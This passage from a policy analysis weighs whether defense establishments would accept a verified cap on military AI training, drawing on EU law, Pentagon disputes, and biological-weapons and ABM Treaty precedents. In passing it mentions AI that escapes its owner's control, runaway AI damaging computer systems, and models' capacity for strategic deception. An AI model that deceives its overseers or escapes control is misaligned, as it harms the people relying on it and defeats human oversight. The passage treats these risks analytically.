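European governments have accepted more regulation of AI than any other large group of states, but they have exempted their armed forces from it. According to The Next Web's *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (2026), this means a European laboratory that refused a military request could rely on its contract but would have no AI regulator to turn to.

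Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems placed on the market, put into service or used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, whether the operator is an army or a contractor. If the operator also uses the system for a civilian purpose, the Act applies to that use. A ministry that trains a model solely for its own military use does not have to notify the European Commission, even if the training compute exceeds the Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

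The European Commission included a military exclusion in its first draft of the EU AI Act in April 2021. National governments, acting through the Council of the EU, then widened it to cover defense and national security. The European Parliament preferred a narrower clause but accepted the wider one in the final negotiations in December 2023. France pressed hardest for the wider wording, according to a January 2025 investigation by the journalism group Investigate Europe, which drew on records of the Council's closed meetings.

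Recital 24 of the Act gives the official reasons. Under the EU treaties, national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state, and it has its own operational needs and national rules. For defense, the recital adds that public international law is the more suitable framework for regulating military AI, including its use in lethal force. These reasons rule out EU regulation but not a treaty like the Scher draft, which would itself be public international law.

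The Council of Europe, a human rights organization with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, adopted its own AI convention in 2024. Article 3 excludes matters of national defense. No ministry had to lobby for this exclusion, because the drafters took the wording from the organization's 1949 founding statute, which put national defense outside its remit. The convention's explanatory report adds that military AI remains subject to international law.

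The same article lets governments exempt activities that protect their national security interests, on the understanding that these activities respect human rights law. It also excludes most research and development on systems not yet in use, so even a civilian training run would largely fall outside the convention. Governments kept defense out of institutions that were never meant to handle it, and they have not created one that would. Neither European text therefore shows that they decided a military training limit would be wrong.

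French policy separates use from development much as China's does. In 2019 Florence Parly, then the armed forces minister, said that France would not entrust life-or-death decisions to a fully autonomous machine. Two years later the ministry's ethics committee agreed that France should renounce such weapons, but it advised continued research into autonomy, partly to avoid falling behind and partly to learn how to defend against enemies that use them. Britain's defense ministry likewise opposes weapons that operate without meaningful human involvement, but in its 2022 AI strategy it set out to adopt AI quickly and widely.

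European companies also make this argument. Mistral, the continent's largest AI laboratory, has built defense models with the German firm Helsing since 2025. When Pope Leo XIV called for AI disarmament, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, replied that as long as Europe had threatening adversaries, "we do need to have our own capabilities," The Next Web reported. Mistral sells to armed forces, so Mensch has a commercial interest in this view, but defense ministries give the same reason.

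### Critics inside and around the establishments

Responding to Meink, Richard Blumenthal, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, challenged the idea that the military can leave the problem to others. He argued that a runaway AI that breaks into websites and damages computer systems endangers the Pentagon as much as any other organization. He said the Pentagon could be very good at assessing risks but had so far avoided assessing this one, according to Népszava.

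Congress's auditors have found evidence for part of his complaint. In 2022 the Pentagon assigned one office to oversee the responsible use of AI. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office had filled only three of its ten authorized positions by February 2026, a month after Hegseth ordered the armed forces to speed up. This shortage makes it hard for the department to claim that its internal checks make outside limits unnecessary.

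Some in the armed forces also have doubts, as the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026) reported in May. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who once led the Pentagon's AI initiatives, criticized its campaign against Anthropic and wrote that "everyone loses in the end," Fortune reported in February. Republican and Democratic lawmakers also raised concerns about the Pentagon's approach.

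Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, asked in September for immediate AI legislation. In *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026), the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, urges Congress to write safeguards into the annual defense bill. An amendment that the House Rules Committee (2026) published in June would require the Pentagon to define tiers of artificial general intelligence, taking into account a model's autonomy and capacity for strategic deception.

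The amendment's tier definitions could help negotiators who wanted to limit capability directly instead of counting FLOP. But the amendment is meant partly to guide intelligence collection, procurement and national strategy for AI competition, so the Pentagon could also use the tiers to decide what to buy next.

Other countries have skeptics too. In 2023 a committee of Britain's House of Lords published *Proceed with Caution*, which urged the government to define autonomous weapons and seek a ban on AI in nuclear command. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University reviewed 59 Chinese-language articles by defense experts for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024). He found that many of the experts doubted that AI systems were trustworthy enough for combat and worried that they could escalate a crisis.

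These critics want better testing, clearer rules on use and more oversight. None proposes a cap on the size of military training runs, and some, like Shanahan, were defending a supplier the military had come to rely on. They show that defense establishments don't all share Hegseth's tolerance for risk, but a minister would find few allies among them for the Scher draft.

### Which objections would a reciprocal, verified limit answer?

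A reciprocal, verified limit would bind each power only while the others complied, and would let each check that the others were complying. It is meant to address the fear that rivals will cheat, which lay behind Sherman's refusal in 2023 and the Pentagon's in 2026. If the United States could see that China had stopped large training runs, and could resume its own if China resumed, stopping would not give China a lead.

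That answer holds only if inspectors can discover cheating before the cheater gains a decisive advantage. In *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, contrasts artificial general intelligence with nuclear weapons, which require enrichment facilities and leave radiological traces. Large data centers are also hard to hide, but better training methods would let a cheater use a smaller one. Better inspection would therefore weaken the objection.

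Many American officials, however, want to stay ahead as well as be protected from cheating. Hegseth's stated goal is "Military AI Dominance," and the officials who ask about China fear losing a lead. An equal limit would let China catch up to that limit without breaking any rule, which verification could confirm but not prevent. A government that insists on staying ahead therefore has a reason to refuse an equal limit even if it trusts the inspectors completely.

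Another objection is that nobody can foresee what armed forces will need. The British defense ministry has declined to adopt an official definition of autonomous weapons, partly because a narrow one could quickly become outdated. Beall thinks artificial general intelligence would overturn most of the assumptions military planners rely on. Hegseth expects AI to redefine military affairs within a decade.

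Rules on how a military uses AI pose a serious difficulty, because a commander may discover during a crisis that a rule forbids the one thing that would help. A training limit causes less of this trouble because it doesn't restrict how permitted models are used, but it does require a government to give up abilities that nobody can yet describe. It helps if a rival gives up the same unknown abilities, but the government may still need them for purposes unrelated to the rival, such as defending networks against criminals. Negotiators could reduce the problem by making the limit temporary or reviewing it every few years.

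Uncertainty about future models also weakens the military's case for refusing limits, because it can't be confident of controlling a larger model if it can't predict what that model will do.

European governments keep the EU out of defense by claiming it as a sovereign power, and the Pentagon used a version of that claim against Anthropic. In September 2025 Kratsios told the UN Security Council that the United States totally rejected attempts by international bodies to impose centralized control over AI. A treaty between states avoids the simplest form of this objection, because governments exercise their sovereignty by signing it and can usually withdraw.

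The Scher draft requires more than a signature, though, because the United States and China must approve its monitored training runs. Those two countries would each have a veto. France, India and Russia would have to let two rivals or allies approve or reject their military research, without having a veto themselves. A ceiling on training that required no approval below it would be less intrusive.

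Defense establishments refuse limits partly to protect their secrets, and this is the only one of their objections that verification makes worse. The EU treaties already let member states withhold information if they consider its disclosure contrary to their essential security interests. In 2001 the United States rejected a proposed inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention, partly because it believed inspections would endanger national security and commercial secrets. The Scher draft would likewise open a ministry's training code and data to outsiders.

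Inspections can expose military secrets, though reciprocity partly offsets this because each side learns about the other. It helps less when a state believes it has more to hide or that its rival's inspectors are better spies. Every additional check that reassures one government about cheating may also expose something the other wants to protect, so negotiators can't settle objections about cheating and secrecy separately.

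Defense officials also worry that a pause would hurt procurement and skills. Hegseth wants a steady supply of new models and has ordered the department to use special hiring and pay powers to recruit AI specialists. The French ethics committee's wish to keep up in research reflects a similar concern. If skilled people leave during a pause and the treaty later collapses, the country that kept its specialists together will recover first. A reciprocal limit would still cause these problems for every party, though perhaps not equally.

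Limits could do less harm than officials fear. The Scher draft would still leave AI specialists some work, such as modest fine-tuning and building specialized systems. The Pentagon has also shown it can adapt quickly. One official told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the department had recently integrated a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release. By September, roughly six months after the talks broke down, it had moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work away from Anthropic, according to Claims Journal. But it was switching to other companies' frontier models, and under a training limit those companies would have no larger models to sell it.

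## Would states give up AI they expect to decide wars?

A defense ministry's willingness to give up larger models depends on what it expects them to do in a war. A common explanation of arms control is that states renounce weapons they think they can do without and keep those they think decisive. If that is right, the prospects for a training limit depend on how decisive states predict the prohibited models would be, because nobody has built them yet.

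### The utility argument

In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), Scharre and Lamberth review attempts to restrain weapons, from ancient rules against poison to current treaties. They argue that states considering a limit weigh the weapon's military value against its "perceived horribleness," which includes needless suffering, harm to civilians and the risk of destabilizing a crisis. Military value counts for more. Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering than chemical weapons, yet the countries that have them keep them, while most countries have renounced gas. Scharre and Lamberth attribute this to the decisive advantage that nuclear weapons give and gas lacks.

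They warn against treating this as a law. Gas has military value because even the threat of it makes enemy troops fight in masks, which slows them down and spoils their aim. Armies often hold back from using effective weapons because they fear retaliation. Germany used poison gas extensively in the Second World War, but never against a power that could retaliate with gas. The United States and the Soviet Union also limited some effective weapons, such as intermediate-range missiles, at least for a time. Those treaties had complicated rules, but only two countries had to agree, and the rules governed what they built and deployed in peacetime, when the temptation to break them was weaker. A training limit would also be a peacetime rule, and few countries can train the largest models.

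Successful bans also tend to have simple rules. Scharre and Lamberth doubt that "no AI" could ever be as clear as "no gas," and compare such a ban to a nineteenth-century pledge to fight without industrial technology. A ceiling in FLOP is much clearer, but they expect technical thresholds to become outdated when a technology is still changing. In 1899 diplomats at The Hague banned projectiles that spread poison gas but overlooked gas released from canisters, which Germany used in the First World War. Better training methods could create a similar loophole in a FLOP ceiling.

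### Biological weapons

The United States had a working biological weapons program when Richard Nixon became president in 1969. *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001) traces its end through declassified documents. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird asked for a review that April because he expected public criticism, which the Vietnam War had sharpened. Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson gave his former colleague Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, studies arguing that the weapons were risky and of limited use. Nixon's science advisers recommended destroying the stockpile, and Laird favored keeping only defensive research.

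Nixon renounced biological weapons on November 25, 1969. He said they had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and could start global epidemics. He also wanted credit as a peacemaker, and had Kissinger tell the White House staff that Nixon's predecessor could not have done it. The United States gave up little, since it kept its nuclear weapons and kept researchers working on defenses in case another country surprised it.

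Nixon acted without waiting for the Soviet Union. His decision, which Kissinger set out in *National Security Decision Memorandum 35*, also included support for a British draft treaty. According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), the draft banned research and provided for on-site verification, but American and Soviet negotiators deleted both provisions. The resulting Biological Weapons Convention, signed in April 1972, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It is therefore a development-based limit that binds armed forces, but it has no inspectors.

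A few months before the signing, the Soviet leadership had secretly approved a huge expansion of its own program. Leitenberg reports that the program came to include 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities. Some of these could have started making thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of receiving an order.

*The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas 2016) reconstructs Moscow's reasons for the program from interviews with former weapons scientists and studies of Soviet military planning, because the Soviet records remain secret. Soviet planners believed they lagged behind the United States in nuclear forces and worried about China's enormous population. Zilinskas concludes that they saw modern biological weapons as "potentially decisive" in a war with either country. They also thought they could keep the program secret.

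Some officials in the Soviet defense ministry considered the existing biological program ineffective and unnecessary for a country with a growing nuclear arsenal, which was close to the American view. They lost the argument to Yefim Smirnov, the general who ran the program, and Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who wanted money to modernize Soviet biology. Ovchinnikov promoted genetic engineering as a source of new weapons. In a remark that may be apocryphal, he said the party leadership would refuse to pay for ten medicines but would fully support one weapon.

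Two nuclear superpowers therefore reached opposite conclusions about the same kind of weapon at about the same time. The weapon's military value was a matter of judgment, and people with money and careers at stake influenced that judgment. The same could happen with AI, because the companies and offices that would build a powerful system also help governments judge its value.

Moscow also doubted that the United States had ended its program. The Soviet security service told weapons scientists that the American program continued. American agencies gave the Soviets some grounds for suspicion. After Nixon's announcement, a double agent working for the FBI and the US Army passed the Soviets false messages that a secret American program still existed. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* notes that this deception may have reinforced Soviet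 suspicions, but Leitenberg concluded from his interviews that it did not affect the decision to cheat. The CIA also kept a small stock of biological agents, including 100 grams of anthrax, in violation of Nixon's order.

Western governments had no defector from the Soviet biological weapons program until 1989. American and British leaders and diplomats pressed Moscow to close it as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Mikhail Gorbachev repeatedly denied that it existed, and Russia admitted to it only in 1992.

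The Soviet Union could sign a ban and break it for two decades because nobody could inspect its laboratories. The United States could tolerate the deception because, according to Leitenberg, the Soviet delivery systems could not reach the continental United States apart from Alaska, and American nuclear weapons would still have deterred an attack. Secret cheating on an AI limit would do much more harm if the forbidden system could decide a war.

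### Chemical weapons and landmines

Governments restricted the use of chemical weapons long before they gave them up. The U.S. Senate's *Senate Executive Report 104-33* explains that the Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited parties from using chemical weapons against each other but did not restrict making or owning them. Many countries, including the United States, also reserved the right to retaliate with gas. Andrian Danilevich, a Soviet general whom Zilinskas quotes, later said that nuclear weapons had made chemical weapons a secondary means of war. The Soviet Union still kept thousands of tons because it would not concede superiority to the United States. Weapons that each side keeps mainly because the other has them are good candidates for a mutual ban.

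The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, bans possession and includes inspections. To secure the treaty, President George H. W. Bush gave up the American right to retaliate with chemical weapons. The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* criticized this concession because the United States had kept its stockpile as a deterrent. William Crowe, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, supported ratification. In *A Pact Critical to the Nation's Security*, he wrote that the military's first question about any arms control agreement is "What do we give up?" and that in this case "we give up nothing." Supporters in the Senate hearing on the *Chemical Weapons Convention* added that the treaty would make other countries follow the American lead by destroying their own weapons. It is easy for commanders to accept a ban on a weapon when they see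 almost no value in having it and would rather not face it.

Landmines were harder to give up, although nobody expects them to decide a war between great powers. In December 1997, 122 countries signed a treaty in Ottawa banning anti-personnel mines, but the United States, Russia and China did not. The United States wanted an exception for the defense of South Korea, where mines would help slow an invasion.

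Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) reports that Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have since left the treaty, with Poland's withdrawal taking effect in February 2026. Ukraine says it has suspended the treaty for the duration of its war with Russia, although the UN and legal experts say the treaty does not allow this. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that mines and other explosive remnants killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, and attributes part of this toll to new use, production and acquisition of the weapons.

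Landmines have changed little since 1997, but Russia's neighbors now have more reason to fear an invasion. Their withdrawals from the Mine Ban Treaty suggest that the utility argument is too narrow in covering only decisive weapons. States may keep any weapon for which they see no good substitute, and they may return to one they have renounced when a threat grows. AI could therefore be hard to give up even if it never decides a war.

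### How useful has military AI been so far?

The US campaign against Iran in 2026, Operation Epic Fury, was the largest test of frontier AI in combat. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that US Central Command used Claude through Palantir's Maven Smart System, a targeting platform, to generate and prioritize roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Operations moved at more than twice the pace of the opening phase of the 2003 Iraq invasion, and the campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days.

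These figures measure speed, but not how many targets were correct, how much the strikes achieved, or how fast the same staff would have worked without Claude. Kane and Chaudhry worry that officers will defer too readily to a model that presents precise coordinates in confident prose. They also report that the Pentagon missed its July deadline for first demonstrations of its priority AI projects.

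AI may be harder to replace in cyber operations. According to *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), senior National Security Agency officials argued that without Anthropic's Mythos, it would be far harder to find and patch weaknesses in the Pentagon's systems. The government was also testing whether Mythos could break into highly protected foreign networks. One recently departed official said shutting Mythos off would amount to "unilateral disarmament."

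The Pentagon's behavior supports the officials' claim. In July the Air Force ordered contractors to remove Anthropic's products from weapons and control software by September 1, then told them within a month they could disregard it for now. The NSA kept using Mythos throughout the dispute. The government has tried to blacklist Anthropic but keeps buying from it, probably because it thinks the product is hard to replace.

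Two military technology officials gave a more mixed account at an industry forum in November, as reported in *Where AI is — and isn't — accelerating military missions today* (Mitchell, 2026). Paul Damchik, who advises Army intelligence, said automatic target recognition had "really earned its place" by taking over work that had occupied analysts for days or months. But he said automated intelligence analysis "doesn't exist today," because analysts still have to exercise judgment that models can't replace. Keith Hardiman, the Air Force's deputy chief information officer, found AI most useful for routine work in areas such as personnel and logistics, and described it as an aid to people. Neither official presented measurements, so their remarks are weaker evidence than a formal evaluation.

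All these benefits came from models that already exist, which the Scher draft would let armed forces keep. Under a training limit, they would give up the additional value of larger models, which nobody could then build. Success in Iran is therefore a strong argument against Miotti's proposal to ban possession of large models, and a weaker one against a cap on new training.

Military adoption of AI may make a cap harder to accept. Scharre and Lamberth point out that states can renounce a weapon more easily before they have built their forces around it. Horowitz and Kahn observe in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* that militaries now want to learn how to use AI safely and effectively. As militaries reorganize around models that improve every few months, their officers may come to depend on the improvements as well as the models.

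### Would superintelligence give a decisive advantage?

Superintelligence, as the treaty drafters define it, would be a much larger step than faster targeting. The argument that it would be decisive starts from the fact that software can be copied. A state with one system better than its best scientists could run thousands of copies to find flaws in enemy networks, design weapons and build an even better successor. If building successors sped up AI development, a lead of a few months could grow into one that no rival could close. CIA Director John Ratcliffe has compared AI's capabilities to "digital nuclear weapons."

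In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of papers by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), political scientist James Fearon argues that even a state with a massive AI-driven economic and military lead could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. The attacker would have to destroy nearly all the rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike or stop any that survived in flight, which skeptics of missile defense have long doubted is possible. It could never rehearse such an attack under real conditions. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, disconnect its control systems from outside networks, or find other ways to deliver a bomb.

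A lead in AI may also be hard to keep. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for four years after 1945, but it could not prevent the Soviet Union from building them. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, argues that adversaries can copy much of what makes American models useful by collecting the output of publicly released versions. A secret military model would be better protected against this. Kane and Chaudhry think military competition depends more on how widely an armed force adopts a technology than on who fields the best version first.

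Fearon makes a good case that superintelligence would not let one nuclear power conquer another, but he does not rule out smaller but very valuable gains. A state could use superior AI to win a naval war or paralyze an opponent's economy without threatening its nuclear forces, and countries without nuclear weapons would have less protection. A system much smarter than its designers might also find a method no one has considered, though this can't be tested in advance.

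Governments will decide based on what they believe, whether or not Fearon is right. In the same collection, Karl Mueller stresses that leaders' expectations about AI affect stability regardless of what it can do. Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous period is before artificial general intelligence arrives, when states are unsure what their rivals have, and that a faster, more transparent race might shorten it. If she is right, a training limit could prolong the uncertainty unless it also helped each side learn more about the other's programs.

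### A decision rule for one state

A government deciding whether to accept a limit can compare four quantities. It should accept if:

C + R > O + L

- C is the expected loss from an AI catastrophe that the limit would avoid.
- R is the rival's forgone advantage, meaning the harm the rival's AI would otherwise have done to this state.
- O is this state's own forgone advantage.
- L is the expected loss from undetected cheating, which is the chance that the rival cheats unnoticed multiplied by the damage if it does.

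The rule follows from comparing each choice with a world in which both sides keep the limit. The state gains O but loses R and C if it refuses, and loses only L if it accepts.

Suppose, for illustration, that an AI catastrophe would do the state 1,000 units of harm and the limit would lower its probability by 5 percentage points. C is then 50. The state is slightly ahead of its rival, so O is 50 and R is 40. Undetected cheating has a 10 percent chance and would do 200 units of harm, so L is 20. The benefits of accepting total 90 and the drawbacks 70, so the state should accept. The table changes one belief at a time, except that the fourth row adds better detection to the change in the third.

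| What the government believes | C | R | O | L | C + R against O + L | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 50 | 40 | 50 | 20 | 90 against 70 | Accept |
| The limit prevents only a 1-point risk of catastrophe | 10 | 40 | 50 | 20 | 50 against 70 | Refuse |
| AI matters three times as much in war | 50 | 120 | 150 | 60 | 170 against 210 | Refuse |
| AI matters three times as much, but undetected cheating has only a 2 percent chance | 50 | 120 | 150 | 12 | 170 against 162 | Accept |
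| Nobody could control the AI, and the limit prevents a 20-point risk | 200 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 200 against 20 | Accept |

In the starting case, the answer changes if the limit reduces the risk of catastrophe by less than 3 percentage points, if the chance of undetected cheating rises above 20 percent, or if the military stakes grow by more than two-thirds with everything else unchanged. In the last row, the rival can't use its AI to win either, so cheating causes a loss of 200 units only because the secret program carries the same 20-point risk of catastrophe.

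If the two states are equally matched, O and R cancel, and the government's decision depends only on whether C is larger than L. Neither side would then lose relative military power under an equal limit with perfect verification, however decisive the AI. This qualifies the utility argument. States may keep decisive weapons because they expect to be ahead, because one hidden violation would do so much damage, or because they need the weapons against someone other than the rival who signs.

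The rule also explains Nixon's choice. The United States put little value on its own biological weapons and could survive Soviet cheating, so both O and L were small even though cheating was very likely. The rule leaves out the option the Soviet leadership took, which was to accept the limit and secretly break it, keeping its own weapons while its rival gave them up. Before signing, a government therefore has to consider whether its rival would gain from doing the same, which depends largely on the odds of detection.

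### Belief in AI's power and belief in its control

A government that comes to believe AI will decide wars has more reason to want it and more reason to fear a rival having it, so O and R in the rule rise together, as does the damage from cheating. The American official who equated losing Mythos with disarmament wanted to keep such a system. Evan Medeiros, a former National Security Council official, sees the fear in Beijing. He says China's leaders recognize a capability gap that may favor the United States and appear more interested in arms control for AI than for nuclear weapons or missile defense. Fear can also tempt a government to sabotage its rival's program instead of negotiating.

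If leaders accept Fearon's view that nuclear deterrence will survive, the military stakes are lower on both sides, and the risk of catastrophe matters more in their decision. Safety advocates who tell officials that superintelligence would be overwhelmingly powerful may have the opposite effect, unless they also persuade officials that nobody could control it. Officials who believed that would see danger in building it but no military advantage, because a system that escapes its owner is useless as a weapon.

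Nixon gave a similar reason for renouncing biological weapons, but the Soviet program suggests that military planners may treat poor control as a technical problem. Smallpox used against China could have spread to neighboring countries, so Zilinskas thinks an agent less likely to spread, such as the Marburg virus, would have made more sense. Soviet scientists did turn Marburg into a weapon. Defense officials could likewise expect engineers to make a powerful AI obedient enough to use. In his January memorandum, Hegseth treated moving too slowly as a greater danger than imperfect alignment, which suggests that the Pentagon still thinks it can get such an AI.

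## How did the ABM Treaty limit the development of missile defenses?

In May 1972, President Nixon signed the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), or ABM Treaty, with the Soviet Union. It restricted defenses against long-range nuclear missiles, limiting what the two countries' armed forces could develop and test as well as what they could deploy. The treaty lasted thirty years and is the clearest case of two rivals restricting the development of their own military technology.

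An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system of that time relied on radars to track incoming warheads and on interceptor missiles to destroy them. The Soviet Union had a system around Moscow, and the United States was building one beside its missile silos in North Dakota and had started another in Montana.

### Why both sides agreed to stay vulnerable

By the late 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union could each badly hurt the other, and neither could prevent it. The argument for preserving this mutual vulnerability is that a government has little reason to attack if it expects to be destroyed in return. Peace then depends on each side's confidence that enough of its missiles would survive a first strike and reach their targets, and an enemy's missile shield weakens that confidence.

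Suppose, with invented numbers, that each side has 1,000 warheads and thinks it can deter an attack if 200 of them would land in retaliation. An enemy that strikes first and destroys 70 percent still leaves enough, because 300 survive. If the enemy also has a defense that stops half of all incoming warheads, only 150 of those 300 get through, which is short of the 200 needed. The same defense is nearly useless against a full attack, because 500 warheads would still get through. To be sure of landing 200 after a first strike, the threatened side would need to start with about 1,333 warheads, and its rival might respond by building more interceptors.

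A partial defense also makes a crisis more dangerous. It works best for whoever strikes first, so each side has more reason to strike early and to fear that the other will.

Kissinger presented the arms-race part of this argument to Congress in June 1972, according to *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* (Burr, 2001), a collection of declassified documents. Recent experience gave it some support, since the Soviet defenses around Moscow had helped persuade the United States to put several warheads on each missile. James Schlesinger, a former defense secretary, later said that officials in the 1960s had considered building up to 40,000 or 50,000 warheads to get through Soviet defenses.

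Nixon and Kissinger did not at first want to preserve mutual vulnerability. In 1969 Kissinger advised Nixon that a ban on missile defenses was probably not in the American interest, because it would make Soviet retaliation more destructive and might weaken a president's resolve in a crisis. The administration proposed a 12-site system called Safeguard. The Senate was so divided that the vice president had to break a tie to save it, and Congress never fully funded it.

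Safeguard's military value was also doubtful. In January 1971, two of Kissinger's staff reported an estimate that four sites would save only about ten of the United States' 1,000 Minuteman missiles from the worst Soviet attack then forecast for 1979. That August, Kissinger privately admitted he had "no military rationale" for the sites protecting missiles. He kept asking for them because the administration had already requested the money and the sites put pressure on the Soviet negotiators.

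Soviet leaders had been enthusiastic about missile defense, but their Moscow system was disappointing. They had apparently planned 128 launchers but stopped at 64. The CIA concluded in 1970 that they had cut back, probably because they recognized that an attacker could overwhelm the system or exhaust its interceptors. In late 1971 the Soviet delegation proposed a ban on nationwide defenses. Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, took this as evidence that Moscow accepted the theory of mutual deterrence, although his delegation also suspected that the proposal was a maneuver to avoid detailed limits on radars and future technology.

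Neither government therefore had to choose between deterrence theory and effective missile defenses. The theory gave them a reason to stop building defenses, but stopping was much easier because the defenses were weak and expensive.

### What the treaty allowed and banned

Article I barred each country from defending its whole territory against long-range missiles or building a "base" for such a defense, for example a network of suitable radars. Article III allowed each country two small systems, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos. Each system could have up to 100 interceptors within a 150-kilometer radius.

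In April 1970 the Americans offered, as one option, to limit each side to a defense of its capital, and the Soviet delegation accepted the idea. In March 1971 the Americans proposed four sites for themselves and one for the Soviet Union. Soviet negotiators rejected this, and Burr traces the eventual compromise partly to a conversation on a flight back from a ski trip in Lapland. A 1974 protocol cut the allowance to one site each. The Soviet Union kept its site at Moscow, and the United States kept the one at its missile field in North Dakota.

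Article V is the closest precedent for a training limit. It prohibited both countries from developing, testing or deploying systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land launchers. Such systems could spread quickly beyond the permitted sites, and interceptors in orbit could defend a whole country. It also banned launchers that could fire several interceptors at once or reload rapidly, since these would have made the limit of 100 launchers much less effective.

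To keep the two sides from getting around the limits, Article VI also prohibited them from giving other weapons, such as anti-aircraft missiles, the ability to stop long-range missiles, or testing those weapons for that purpose. It required any new early-warning radar to be on the edge of the country and face outward, so that it would be of little help in guiding interceptors over the interior.

The negotiators reinforced this with a numerical threshold, similar to a FLOP limit on AI training. The *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements Regarding the Treaty* (1972) measured a radar's potential by multiplying its average power in watts by its antenna area in square meters. With several exceptions, neither side could deploy a phased-array radar (one that steers its beam electronically) with a potential above three million. A radar that sent out an average of 30,000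 watts through a 100-square-meter antenna would be exactly at the limit. The number came from one of the two large American radars under construction in North Dakota. According to the Department of State (1972), the limit did not affect any radar that the United States planned to build for other purposes.

Some American officials, including the Joint Chiefs of Staff, opposed using the treaty to restrict lasers and other new weapons. David Packard, the deputy defense secretary, favored restrictions, and his support may have been decisive. In August 1971 Nixon told his negotiators to seek a ban on new kinds of defense, except for research and development on fixed land-based systems. Because the United States was interested in ground-based lasers, he also ordered them not to discuss future systems in detail.

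Soviet negotiator Aleksandr Shchukin objected that no serious treaty had ever prohibited "something unknown." Defense officials now make a similar objection to limits on AI, since nobody can say what larger models will do. The ABM negotiators resolved the problem in two ways. Article II defined an ABM system by its function, as any system to counter strategic missiles in flight, and described it as "currently consisting of" interceptors, launchers and radars. Agreed Statement D added that if either side created a system based on "other physical principles," the two would have to discuss specific limits, and neither could deploy it until they agreed.

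The table shows how the rules applied to different technologies on the reading that both governments followed until 1985.

| Type of defense | Laboratory research | Field testing | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interceptors and radars at fixed sites on land | Allowed | Allowed at agreed ranges, with no more than 15 launchers in total | Up to 100 interceptors at a permitted site |
| Fixed systems on land using new principles, such as lasers | Allowed | Allowed at agreed ranges | Banned unless both sides agreed to amend the treaty |
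| Any system at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers | Allowed | Banned | Banned |

Each country monitored the other with satellites and other intelligence equipment, which the treaty called "national technical means," and the treaty provided for no inspectors. Article XII prohibited both countries from interfering with this equipment or deliberately hiding their activities from it. A joint commission discussed suspected violations. This monitoring was enough for most purposes because launchers and large radars stood in the open and took years to build. If one country had attempted a breakout, a rapid move to build what the treaty forbade, the other would have seen it well before it was finished.

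The U.S. Senate approved the treaty by 88 votes to 2. The treaty had no end date, but either country could leave on six months' notice if "extraordinary events" had jeopardized its supreme interests. The United States announced during the talks that it might withdraw if the two sides failed to agree on broader limits on offensive missiles within five years. They did not reach an agreement in that time, but the United States stayed in the treaty.

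### Where research ended and development began

Article V banned development but did not define it. In 1972 Smith told senators that the ban would apply once a prototype or a rough working model left the laboratory for field testing. Soviet negotiators seem to have accepted this, although the two sides never wrote it into a formal definition. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty at a Glance*, neither country could check what the other did inside its laboratories, so laboratory work remained allowed.

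A 1989 visit to a Soviet laser site showed how little outside observers could learn about a laboratory. American intelligence agencies had worried for years about a laser at Sary Shagan, the Soviet test range in Kazakhstan. The building drew five megawatts of electricity and had a large device for aiming a beam, and the Pentagon believed the laser could attack satellites. When Soviet officials let a group of Americans inside, the visitors found a 20-kilowatt laser, about a hundredth as powerful as the largest American one. The agencies had correctly identified a major laser site but greatly overestimated what was in it.

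A large AI training run resembles laboratory research in that it takes place indoors and produces a file that no satellite can photograph. It also resembles a field test, because it requires a large building full of chips and a great deal of power, and is the expensive step that turns a design into a working system. A satellite can find a data center but can't tell whether its chips are training a new model or running an old one, just as satellites could find the laser building at Sary Shagan but couldn't measure the laser.

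AI can also become dangerous earlier in its development than missile defenses did. A laser that worked in the laboratory still needed many years of testing before it could stop a missile, so a ban on field tests came early enough. An AI model already works when its training run ends. An exact copy of the 1972 rule would keep models out of field trials but let armed forces train any model they liked, and training is the step that safety advocates fear most. A training limit therefore has to apply earlier than the ABM Treaty did, and enforcing it requires more than satellites.

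Small experiments with new algorithms resemble the laboratory research of 1972 more than large training runs do. The ABM negotiators didn't restrict laboratory research because they couldn't monitor it, but the Scher draft tries to restrict these experiments. The ABM precedent therefore supports the draft's ceiling on large training runs better than its limits on research.

### The fight over "Star Wars"

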